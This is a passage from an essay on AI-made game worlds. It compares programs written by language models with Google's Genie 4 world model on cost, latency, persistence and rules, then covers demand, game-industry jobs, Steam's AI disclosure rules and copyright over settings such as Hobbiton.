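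3. It draws a picture from the new state.

The language model that wrote the program takes no part in this. If $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the player's action, the program computes

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

where $f$ stands for the rules.

Genie keeps no such list. Its researchers explain in Google's *Ask a Techspert* that the model simulates everything itself, "with no game engine running in the background". A visit goes like this:

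1. The user describes a place and a character, or supplies a picture.
2. The model generates an opening frame.
3. The user presses a key, and the signal travels over the internet to Google's chips in a data centre.
4. The model computes the next frame from the description, the key press and earlier frames.
5. The new frame travels back to the user's screen and joins the history that the model uses for later ones.

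The last three steps repeat 24 times a second. If $x_t$ is a frame and $d$ is the description, then roughly

$$x_{t+1} \sim p(x \mid x_{t-k}, \dots, x_t, a_t, d)$$

which means that the model picks the next frame partly at random, given the last $k+1$ frames, the action and the description. Jack Parker-Holder, who leads the research, calls Genie "more of a language model than a classic video model" in heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, because ordinary video generators produce a whole clip at once.

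Google showed Genie 3 in August 2025 and opened it to some paying subscribers in January 2026. It announced the newest version, *Genie 4* by Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), on 27 October and gave developers access on 19 November. In May, heise online had listed moving people, ambient sound and 4K resolution as beyond Genie, but five months later Genie 4 had the first two.

| | Program written by a model | Genie 4 |
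|---|---|---|
| Wait before playing | 17 minutes to many hours | Moments, plus any queue |
| Response to a key press | Usually under 0.1 seconds | 0.2 to 0.5 seconds |
| Cost of making | About $23 for a small game | Almost nothing |
| Cost per hour of play | A few cents of electricity | About $363 |
| Longest visit | No limit | 2 minutes |
| Things behind the player | Stay as they were | May change |
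| Rules | Exact, as written | Approximate, as learned |
| What remains afterwards | The program | A video and the prompt |

### Two kinds of waiting

Genie starts quickly because it needs only an opening frame before the user can move. Google's *Get started with Project Genie*, a help page from before Genie 4, gives the generation time as "a few moments", although users may have to queue at busy times. Of the games written as code, Willison's second raccoon game took 52 minutes to make and the first version of Salge's alien game took 17.

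Once play begins, a world written as code responds faster than one generated frame by frame. 凤凰网's *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026) gives Genie 4's response time as 0.2 to 0.5 seconds on a good connection. Controls stutter noticeably if the round trip to the server takes more than 150 milliseconds, and Google serves the model only from the United States. A player who has 0.3 seconds to block a sword will often be too late, even if they react at once, but the delay matters much less on a walk around Hobbiton.

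During a Genie 4 session, a user can type a request for a larger change, such as snow or a new character, and see it in one or two seconds. An agent that has to edit and test a program usually needs minutes to make such a change.

### When code becomes cheaper

Suppose that a program costs $C$ to make and almost nothing to run, while frame generation costs nothing to set up and $g$ per hour. After $h$ hours the program has cost $C$ and the generated world $gh$, so code is cheaper once

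$$h > \frac{C}{g}$$

Google charges $17.50 per million tokens for Genie 4's video and counts 240 tokens per frame, according to 凤凰网. At 24 frames a second, that gives

$$g = 240 \times 24 \times 3600 \times \frac{\$17.50}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx \$363$$

The figure matches Google's August price for Gemini Omni Flash, which makes ordinary video clips. That model had the same rate per token, which also worked out to 10 cents a second.

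If $C$ is Karpathy's $10 budget, code is cheaper than Genie after 99 seconds. The raccoon game, which is playable and cost $23.28, breaks even after 3 minutes 51 seconds, and INK TIDE, the $423 boat-racing game, after 70 minutes. The $14,710 shooter level would need more than 40 hours to break even. Genie is therefore much cheaper for a person who wants one look at a spectacular place.

Each Genie 4 session ends after 120 seconds and costs about $12 by then, so no single session can cost as much as the raccoon game. A three-hour session would cost about $1,089 if Google allowed it. For three hours to cost $10, the price would have to fall by 99%, to about $3.33 an hour. If the price halved every six months, which is only a guess, that would take more than three years.

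Subscribers don't pay these prices directly, because making worlds in Project Genie, Google's public app, uses none of their AI credits, according to the help page. A company selling Genie worlds would pay them and would also be subject to Google's limits. The highest of the three tiers that 凤凰网 lists allows ten sessions at once and 1,000 requests a day. The company would also have to end each session explicitly, because Google keeps generating the world and charging for it after a customer closes the page.

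### Realism at a flat rate

Genie's great strength is how its worlds look. Starling Lab (2026), a group at Stanford, gave Genie 3 a 1930s photograph of migrant workers and explored beyond the photograph's edges. Everything there was synthetic, but it looked like more documentation of the same place.

A language model that writes a program has to describe each fold of cloth or find a rule that produces it. Genie has learned from video what cloth looks like. It also costs the same per frame whatever the frame shows, so the packed 1980s Japanese railway station in Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* costs no more per second than an empty meadow. In a program, passengers who all look and behave differently need a lot of extra code.

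The program can be sharper and smoother, though. Genie 4 is fixed at 720p, a fairly low resolution by now, and 24 frames a second, while the underwater world that Fable 5.2 wrote runs at 180 frames a second.

### What happens behind the player's back

A program keeps the coordinates of Bilbo's teapot in memory even while the player looks away. In Genie, the only record of the teapot is the frames that show it. In *Storytelling with AI World Models*, vdsabev describes a Genie 3 demonstration in which a mountain ledge disappeared when the player turned around. The essay treats this as a worse flaw than the cost, because a story needs a place that persists.

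Genie does have some visual memory, which *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) puts at about a minute. Parker-Holder and Fruchter show a ruined temple where the trees stay the same as they go in and out of view. They chose that clip and vdsabev chose a failure, so neither example shows how often objects persist. But a player who leaves the kitchen for ten minutes is gone much longer than the minute Google reports.

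Longer memory takes more computation. By Google's count, one minute of Genie 4 is 345,600 tokens and an hour is 20.7 million. If every new frame drew on all the earlier ones, the computation would grow as it does with the agents' rereading, and here the model also has to produce a new frame every 42 milliseconds. 凤凰网 reports that Genie 4 instead uses a rolling window of frames, which limits the computation but loses anything that appears only in older frames.

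Mistakes also build up, because each frame is based on earlier ones, including their faults. The Genie 3 help page lists pictures that get darker over time. Google DeepMind says objects in Genie 4 can still shift or drift, more noticeably in longer sessions and after several complicated changes.

Genie 4 produces better images than Genie 3 but doesn't allow longer sessions. Google DeepMind says Genie 4 supports "around a minute" of continuous interaction. Developers can run it for two minutes, but the first 45 to 90 seconds are the most coherent. Google has raised the limit for Genie 3 in its app from one minute to three, so people can now spend longer in Genie 3's worlds than in Genie 4's.

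### Rules, and things nobody planned

In a game written as code, a rule opens a locked door only if the player has the key. Genie has no such rule, only learned patterns of how doors usually behave. One commenter quoted a list of Genie 3's failures that included one-on-one fights and simple sequences of actions, such as collecting a key and unlocking a door. Google DeepMind still describes complex interactions among users and several independent characters as a research problem for Genie 4.

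Keeping score is also difficult. One of Google DeepMind's prompts asks for a realistic ski run with coin-like targets. Genie can draw the coins, but no code counts them. Displaying a score would be hard too, because Genie 4 often produces legible text only when the opening description contains it, and a score changes during play.

Genie handles unplanned actions better than a coded world does. In the earlier example, a player acting as Frodo throws the ring into a pond. A program needs code for this in advance, and without it the ring stays in his hand. A Genie user can type that Frodo throws the ring, and the model can draw the throw and the splash. But nothing records that the ring is gone, which becomes a problem later in the story, because a plot with lasting consequences needs a stored state.

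### What the player can keep

Kobsik points out that people can open and change the code Opus 5 writes, while Genie 3's worlds exist only as a video stream. The same is true of Genie 4, which builds no lasting 3D objects and doesn't let anyone re-enter a session that has ended. In Project Genie, a user can download a video or run the same prompt again, which may produce a different world. Friends therefore can't visit the same world, but Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) write in *Project Genie* that other people can build on a user's prompt.

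This matters less for Karpathy's forecast because he imagined short-lived worlds. But people don't always know what they will want to keep. Toumbourou's nephews were adding to their game within a day, and with a Genie world they would have had nothing to add to.

Push to Talk argues that world models shouldn't be judged as copies of existing games, because they are closer to a new medium, a kind of interactive video. That is fair to Genie, which may be good for things that games don't do. But it doesn't help a customer who wants to play through a story, and Genie's makers told heise online that they think mainly about training robots and simulating disasters.

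### Combining the two

In the cheapest combination, which is already common, an image generator makes pictures once and a program moves them around. Toumbourou's fighting game and the raccoon game, with its generated textures, both work this way. Many commercial games go a little further with Nvidia's DLSS, in which a neural network sharpens the picture and adds frames while ordinary code runs the game.

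TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren’t ready for real-world applications* (2025) proposed a fuller division of labour. A generative model would lay out the world in a standard 3D format, a physics engine would handle movement, and a game engine would keep track of the objects, so the teapot would again have stored coordinates.

Genie 4 itself combines two kinds of model. Gemini, Google's family of language models, interprets the user's requests and plans what should happen next, and Genie draws it. In a robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon wrote a multi-step plan and passed each step to Genie 4 as a caption while the simulation ran. A game could use the same method, with a program that stores who has the ring and sends Genie captions describing what to show. The world would then have reliable rules, but Genie might still draw the ring on the wrong finger, and the player would still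 pay $363 an hour.

### Which route the forecast needs

Karpathy needs code for a world made in advance. A player who spends an evening in Hobbiton needs the kitchen to stay where it was, and within minutes of play, code costs less than generating every frame. The main drawback is the wait while the world is made, but Salge's 17 minutes is already shorter than many game downloads.

A language model can extend a program while someone plays, so a world that changes during play doesn't have to be generated frame by frame, though Genie is clearly better for changes to weather or scenery. If each new room takes 1,500 tokens of code and 5,000 tokens of thinking, Opus 5 would need about two minutes to write it, at a cost of about 16 cents at August prices. If the player enters a new room every five minutes, the model would finish each one in time, and the writing would cost about $2 an hour. Rereading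 the program would add a little more. Even at several times that price, this would be far cheaper than Genie.

In the online game Spawn, people can already change a shared world while they are in it. For Karpathy's private worlds, code looks more promising than frame-by-frame generation, since earlier choices stay in the program's state. Testing is the weak point, because two minutes leaves little time to run a bot through a new cellar.

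## Who would want these worlds, who would lose work and who owns the stories

Programmers with AI tools write far more code than they used to, and stores are filling up with new apps and games. But people aren't spending more time on new apps, which is bad news for anyone who hopes to sell AI-made games to strangers. Karpathy's worlds would never go on sale, so we can't use store figures to judge whether people want them. The law may also be an obstacle, because many of the stories people would most like to enter belong to someone.

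### More software but no more use

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. It compared each programmer who started using an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, because programmers from the same year might have been using AI privately.

The programmers' gains shrank with each step towards a finished product. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer and agents that work alone.

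| What the researchers counted | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 1,630% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

The figure for releases leaves out agents that work alone, since those can't release software themselves.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with weak links. Each stage combines what arrives from the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing changes, and more of one is a poor substitute for the other. Suppose that the amount arriving at a stage grows by a factor of $x$ while people work on it no faster than before. With the values that best fit the autocomplete data, the output of that stage grows by a factor of

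$$y = \left(0.75\,x^{-3} + 0.25\right)^{-1/3}$$

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, which gives a predicted rise of about 55% in files changed. The measured rise was 51%. However large $x$ becomes, $y$ never exceeds 1.59, so even an infinitely fast code writer would raise the next stage's output by only 59%.

The researchers also looked at four software stores: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, except on SourceForge, where it has changed little. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the stores, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. The new apps may be worse, or people may not come across them, but the data can't show which.

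Demirer, interviewed by Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity*, blames the lag in releases on ways of working that date from before AI. If he is right, releases could catch up as companies reorganise.

### Why private worlds go uncounted

A game made for one family skips most of the stages where the gains disappeared. Nobody has to approve the code, write a shop page or help strangers find the game, so the 59% limit may not apply. Someone still has to play the game and report any problems.

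Games that people make for themselves also don't show up in shops' download totals. Toumbourou's nephews could play their fighting game every weekend for a year without adding a single download. Demirer and colleagues say their data leave out software that organisations build only for internal use, and Steam, the largest shop for PC games, isn't one of the four shops they cover.

When the researchers checked GitHub's internal records for November 2025, they found that their public measure had picked up only 24% of the people using agents that work alone. Most of the others were presumably writing private code for their employers rather than building game worlds, but a boom in private worlds could begin without showing up in figures like these.

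That doesn't mean one has begun. The nearest evidence concerns organisations that build their own tools. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 with 1,719 responses. Of those who answered, 32% said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. But nobody has measured how much money was involved, and purchased software still gained a larger share of American investment.

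Malo and colleagues compare the price of buying software with the full cost of building it, including checks, maintenance and failures. By that measure, a game world for one evening is cheap to build, because it needs no maintenance and a family would lose only the evening and perhaps $20 if it broke. But a company that builds its own PDF editor can save money by cancelling a subscription. A family has no subscription that a private game world would replace, so it has to want the world for its own sake.

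### A crowded shop

Anyone who offers a game to strangers competes with a great many others. Indie-Games.eu's *Steam Released Nearly 9,000 New Games in Just Five Months of 2026* (2026) reports that 21,489 games came out on Steam in 2025, or about 59 a day. Inven Global's *Approximately 12,000 Releases in H1, Up 19% Year-over-Year* (2026) reports that growth continued in the first half of 2026 and that a record 720 games came out in one week in August. Of those, 530 had fewer than ten reviews at the end of the month, though they had been on sale for only about a week and had little time to collect them. But according to WN Hub (2026), only about 3% of the games released in 2025 ever had 100 people playing at once.

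Much of the growth in Steam releases comes from games that disclose AI content. For *Three years of AI on Steam* (2026), the analyst fragwyz checked the shop pages of 53,597 games released from July 2023 to July 2026. Monthly releases rose from about 1,030 to 1,320 for games that disclosed no AI content, and from about 13 to 530 for games that did. CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) reports that the share of new games disclosing AI content had reached almost half by October. fragwyz had expected it to reach that level in 2027 or 2028, though the two counts may treat late disclosures differently.

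Most of these makers earn very little. fragwyz estimates sales from the number of reviews, a rough method, and finds that the median game with any reviews has made about $300. Steam takes 30%, which leaves $210. That wouldn't pay the hypothetical programmer from earlier for a single day, but it is nine times the token bill for Willison's raccoon game. Games made this cheaply can therefore keep appearing in large numbers even if hardly anyone plays them.

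Players' time isn't growing to match. Newzoo's *2026 PC and Console Gaming Report* (2026) describes total playing time worldwide as flat, with the top 20 games taking more than half of it. New releases have taken a steady 12–13% of playing time for three years, according to gamedevreports (2026), in *Newzoo*.

PC players do look beyond the biggest hits. MMOHuts' *Newzoo says games outside the Top 20 are taking a bigger share* reports that games outside the top 20 went from 33% of PC playing time in 2022 to 45% in 2025. This is weak evidence of demand for small worlds, because the games that gained include huge ones by professional studios. PC Gamer's *Analysts say PC gaming is now the one platform* (2026) mentions *Cyberpunk 2077*, *Elden Ring* and *Skyrim*.

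If private worlds became popular, they could still hurt sales of new games. If they took 5% of all playing time, all of it from new releases, those releases would lose about 40% of their 12–13% share. The 5% is invented, and people might give up television instead, but a small change in habits could matter a lot to a studio launching a game.

### Relatives and strangers

A game can delight the family it was made for and still have no commercial value. Toumbourou's nephews cared about one character's special move because the character was their great-grandmother. A stranger would see an ordinary fighting game, and in a week like August's record week, it would be one of about 100 new games that day.

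Young players may be the most willing customers. In a survey by Bain & Company, a third of players aged 13 to 17 said they most wanted open content made by other users, compared with at most 15% of players aged 50 and over. Amateur worlds with crude graphics already have a large audience. *Roblox*, where people make games for each other, accounts for 9.7% of PC playing time, according to gamedevreports.

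But people mostly go to *Roblox* to play with others, which supports only half of Karpathy's forecast. A child who wants to show her friends a castle needs a world they can all enter, more like the shared game Spawn than a private Hobbiton that disappears after one evening.

### What game makers use AI for

The Game Developers Conference, an annual industry meeting, surveyed more than 2,300 people for its *2026 State of the Game Industry* and found that 36% used generative AI at work. The share was 30% at game studios and 58% at publishers, support companies and marketing firms.

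GDC then asked these users what they did with it. The last column gives their answers as shares of everyone in the survey, because shares of users alone make use look heavier than it was.

| Task | Share of AI users | Share of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Research and brainstorming | 81% | 29% |
| Help with code | 47% | 17% |
| Prototypes | 35% | 13% |
| Testing and debugging | 22% | 8% |
| Making assets, such as art | 19% | 7% |
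| Features that players use | 5% | 2% |

Cheap worlds probably help studios most with prototyping. A designer who can get a playable sketch within an hour, for the price of lunch, can try ten ideas and throw nine away. Players never see flaws such as the floating windows. An audio director in New York said at GDC that none of their studio's AI output reaches players.

Players also don't see code, which may explain why people who use AI use it for code more than twice as often as for generating assets. Testing still requires people to judge whether a game is fun.

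Art is the most disputed use. In the GDC survey, 64% of visual and technical artists thought generative AI was bad for the industry, as did 63% of designers and writers and 59% of programmers. The survey has no separate category for using AI to design a game's rules, and the closest is brainstorming.

Half of Steam's new games now disclose AI content, but few people in the survey made assets with AI. This may be because the survey came out in January 2026, before most of the models in the earlier sections existed. It also mainly covers people with jobs in the industry, while fragwyz's flood includes many cheap games that sold almost nothing. In a sample of the unsuccessful games, 72% of the disclosures mentioned AI art. Among games with at least 1,000 reviews, the share was 57%, and AI voices and translations were about three times as common as in the unsuccessful games.

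### Jobs

Game workers have had a terrible few years, but it is hard to say how much of that is due to AI. In GDC's survey, 17% of respondents had been laid off in the previous 12 months and another 11% in the year before. Nearly half of those laid off hadn't found new work.

GDC asked people which reasons their companies had given for layoffs, and allowed up to three answers. Restructuring came first at 43%, followed by budget cuts and market conditions at 38% each. Only about 6% picked automation or AI. Companies have some reason to avoid naming AI, since it would anger the remaining staff, and a number of workers blamed it in their own comments. One business director in Washington State said they had already lost a job to it. So some people have lost work to AI, but the survey gives no reliable count, and the stronger models of 2026 came too late to affect the results.

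The effect on jobs can only be forecast. An animator loses no work when someone who would never have hired one generates a $10 Hobbiton, but freelancers lose all of their commissions from a studio that generates the 200 background objects it used to order from them. Lower costs could also lead studios to make more games and hire more people, but only if players bought those games. Carmack left open whether game jobs would shrink as farm jobs did. Farming lost workers partly because people can eat only so much, and flat playing time suggests a similar limit on demand for games.

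### Welcome and refusal

In GDC's survey, 52% of respondents thought generative AI was having a bad effect on the game industry, and 7% thought it was having a good one. A year earlier, 30% thought the effect was bad. GDC changed its survey in between and warns against comparing years, but the changes alone are unlikely to explain a rise that large.

People who welcome the tools often work alone or in very small teams. A solo developer in Germany would use AI for anything too big for one person and a few freelancers, arguing that "It is worse to NOT make the game." An executive at a young independent studio said that AI lets a small team achieve more. A neurodivergent marketing consultant uses it to break large ideas into manageable tasks. These people couldn't afford to hire someone for the work, so they aren't using AI in place of an employee.

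The main objections in the 1,600 written answers were to the use of artists' work as training data, the energy that models consume and the loss of jobs. In about 30% of the answers, people opposed any use of AI. An artist in Ukraine called AI theft but had to use it or be fired. A former production manager in California, recently laid off, argued that the only problem AI solves is that people with money have to pay people without money.

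The owner of a Norwegian studio said it has no use for a tool that makes assets, "because creating the game is what gives us joy". This objection would still apply if the tool were trained on licensed data and ran on clean energy.

Many developers are somewhere in between. One solo developer in Washington State said it was impossible to compete without some AI, but refused to put any of its output into the game.

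### What Valve requires

Valve, the company that runs Steam, requires sellers to describe their use of AI before it reviews a game. Valve's *Content Survey* divides AI content into two kinds:

- Pre-generated content is anything that AI helped to create during development. The seller promises that it is neither illegal nor infringing, and Valve checks it as it would check human work.
- Live-generated content is anything that AI creates while someone plays. The seller also has to explain what stops the AI from producing illegal material, and Valve doesn't allow live-generated sexual content for adults.

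The guide lists code as an example of pre-generated content, but the form that sellers fill in is narrower. GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact* quotes the section as covering "content that ships with your game, and is consumed by players", such as artwork and sound, but not tools that make development more efficient.

A game like Karpathy's scene blurs that distinction because the code is the artwork. A seller would be wise to disclose it. If the model also generated new rooms during play, the stricter rules would apply, and the seller would have to cover the cost of running the model through the game's price, a subscription or in-game purchases.

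Valve also now requires someone to run a game through Steam for at least five minutes before it will review the game, Harper (2026) reports in *Valve Forces Steam Devs To Play Their Own Games*. Dent (2026) reports in *Valve just changed its Steam release rules* that the rule is meant to reduce a backlog caused by the large number of new games, many of them made with AI.

### How players react to the label

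Tim Sweeney, who runs Epic Games, thinks Steam's AI disclosure labels ruin a game's chances. Koselke (2026), in *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"*, quotes him comparing the label to a scarlet letter. Sweeney has a commercial interest in the dispute because Epic runs a rival store. The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026) reports that the composer Joris de Man and the developer Mike Bithell disagree with him and believe players should be told about AI use. Most of the industry seems to agree with them. Chen (2026), in *Steam AI Disclosure Linked to Fewer Positive Reviews*, cites a survey in which 88.4% of game workers supported disclosure.

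Labelled games appear to sell worse. When fragwyz compared games from the same month, those with a label were only 55% as likely as the others to reach 100 reviews, and this hadn't improved in two years. Chen reports that labelled games also get fewer positive reviews on average, which could just mean that fewer people play them.

None of this shows that the label itself puts players off. Someone who generates a game's pictures in a weekend has probably put less work into the rest of it too, and players may be reacting to that. Comparing a game's sales just before and just after it added the label would come much closer to isolating the label's effect. That comparison is possible for the 22% of AI games with significant revenue that added the label after release, many of them around the time Valve rewrote its policy in January 2026.

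Dislike of AI would reduce the number of people who order private worlds, but those who did order one would already know that AI made it.

### Who owns Hobbiton

Several owners hold rights to Middle-earth. The Tolkien Estate manages the copyright in the books. Middle-earth Enterprises, which the Swedish games company Embracer Group bought in 2022, holds the rights to make games, films and merchandise from *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Hobbit*. Warner Bros. has rights in Peter Jackson's films, including their designs. Because Opus 5 made Bag End look as it does in the films, someone who sold that scene could face legal complaints from Warner Bros. as well as Embracer.

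The Lord of the Rings will be out of copyright in Britain from 2044, because copyright there generally lasts for 70 years after the author's death and Tolkien died in 1973. In the United States, the first volume is protected until the end of 2049.

Making a Hobbiton at home is safer than publishing one, partly because the owner would probably never find out, but it isn't automatically legal. American law gives the owner control over adaptations, with no general exception for private ones. A family would have to rely on fair use, for which courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much was taken and the effect on the owner's market. In 1984, the Supreme Court decided that people could record television programmes at home to watch later. A throwaway world for one evening has a similarly private purpose and would do little harm to the market for official games.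 The comparison is imperfect, though, because recording a programme doesn't adapt it.

Publishing a work based on someone else's story changes how the law treats it and makes legal trouble more likely. Demetrious Polychron wrote a sequel to *The Lord of the Rings* and sent it to the Tolkien Estate. The serious trouble came after he put it on sale and, in 2023, sued the Estate and Amazon, claiming that a television series had copied his book. He lost, and a judge then ordered him to destroy every copy. Karpathy put his scene's code online for anyone to use, so he can't call it private, though it helps that he charged nothing.

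### The company in the middle

If a family orders a world from a company, the company is a much better target for a lawsuit than the family. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and Shrek, and Warner Bros. Discovery filed its own suit that September. The studios argue that Midjourney itself copies the characters when it produces pictures for paying subscribers.

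A Chinese court had already accepted a similar argument. In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court held the operator of an AI service responsible for pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman, although users had typed the requests. The operator had to pay only 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) in damages, but it also had to stop its service from producing such pictures. A business that sold custom versions of Hobbiton could face the same demand, and having only one player in each world would not be a defense.

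A licence would solve this, and it needn't cost much. A 10% royalty would add $1 to a $10 world. Getting permission would be harder, because owners like to control what happens to their characters, and a customer can ask for anything.

Models already refuse some requests. Opus 5, for example, made a scene from *Neuromancer* but wouldn't use the novel's text verbatim because of copyright. The commenter who had asked for the scene found this ironic, and another called it hypocritical, since AI companies train their models on other people's writing. It was also odd to refuse only the text. Copying sentences is the most obvious kind of infringement, but turning someone's novel into an animation normally needs permission too. One refusal doesn't establish a general policy, and Opus 5 did build a scene from Tolkien's paragraph, so customers can't be sure in advance which requests a model will accept.

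Customers can avoid most of this by giving up the names. Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, not the idea itself, so anyone can use small people who live in hillsides and dislike adventures. After a legal threat in the 1970s, the makers of *Dungeons & Dragons* renamed their hobbits "halflings" and went on selling the game. Customers can sail with Long John Silver in *Treasure Island* without anyone's permission because the book's copyright has expired, and a model has probably learned that story almost as well as Tolkien's.
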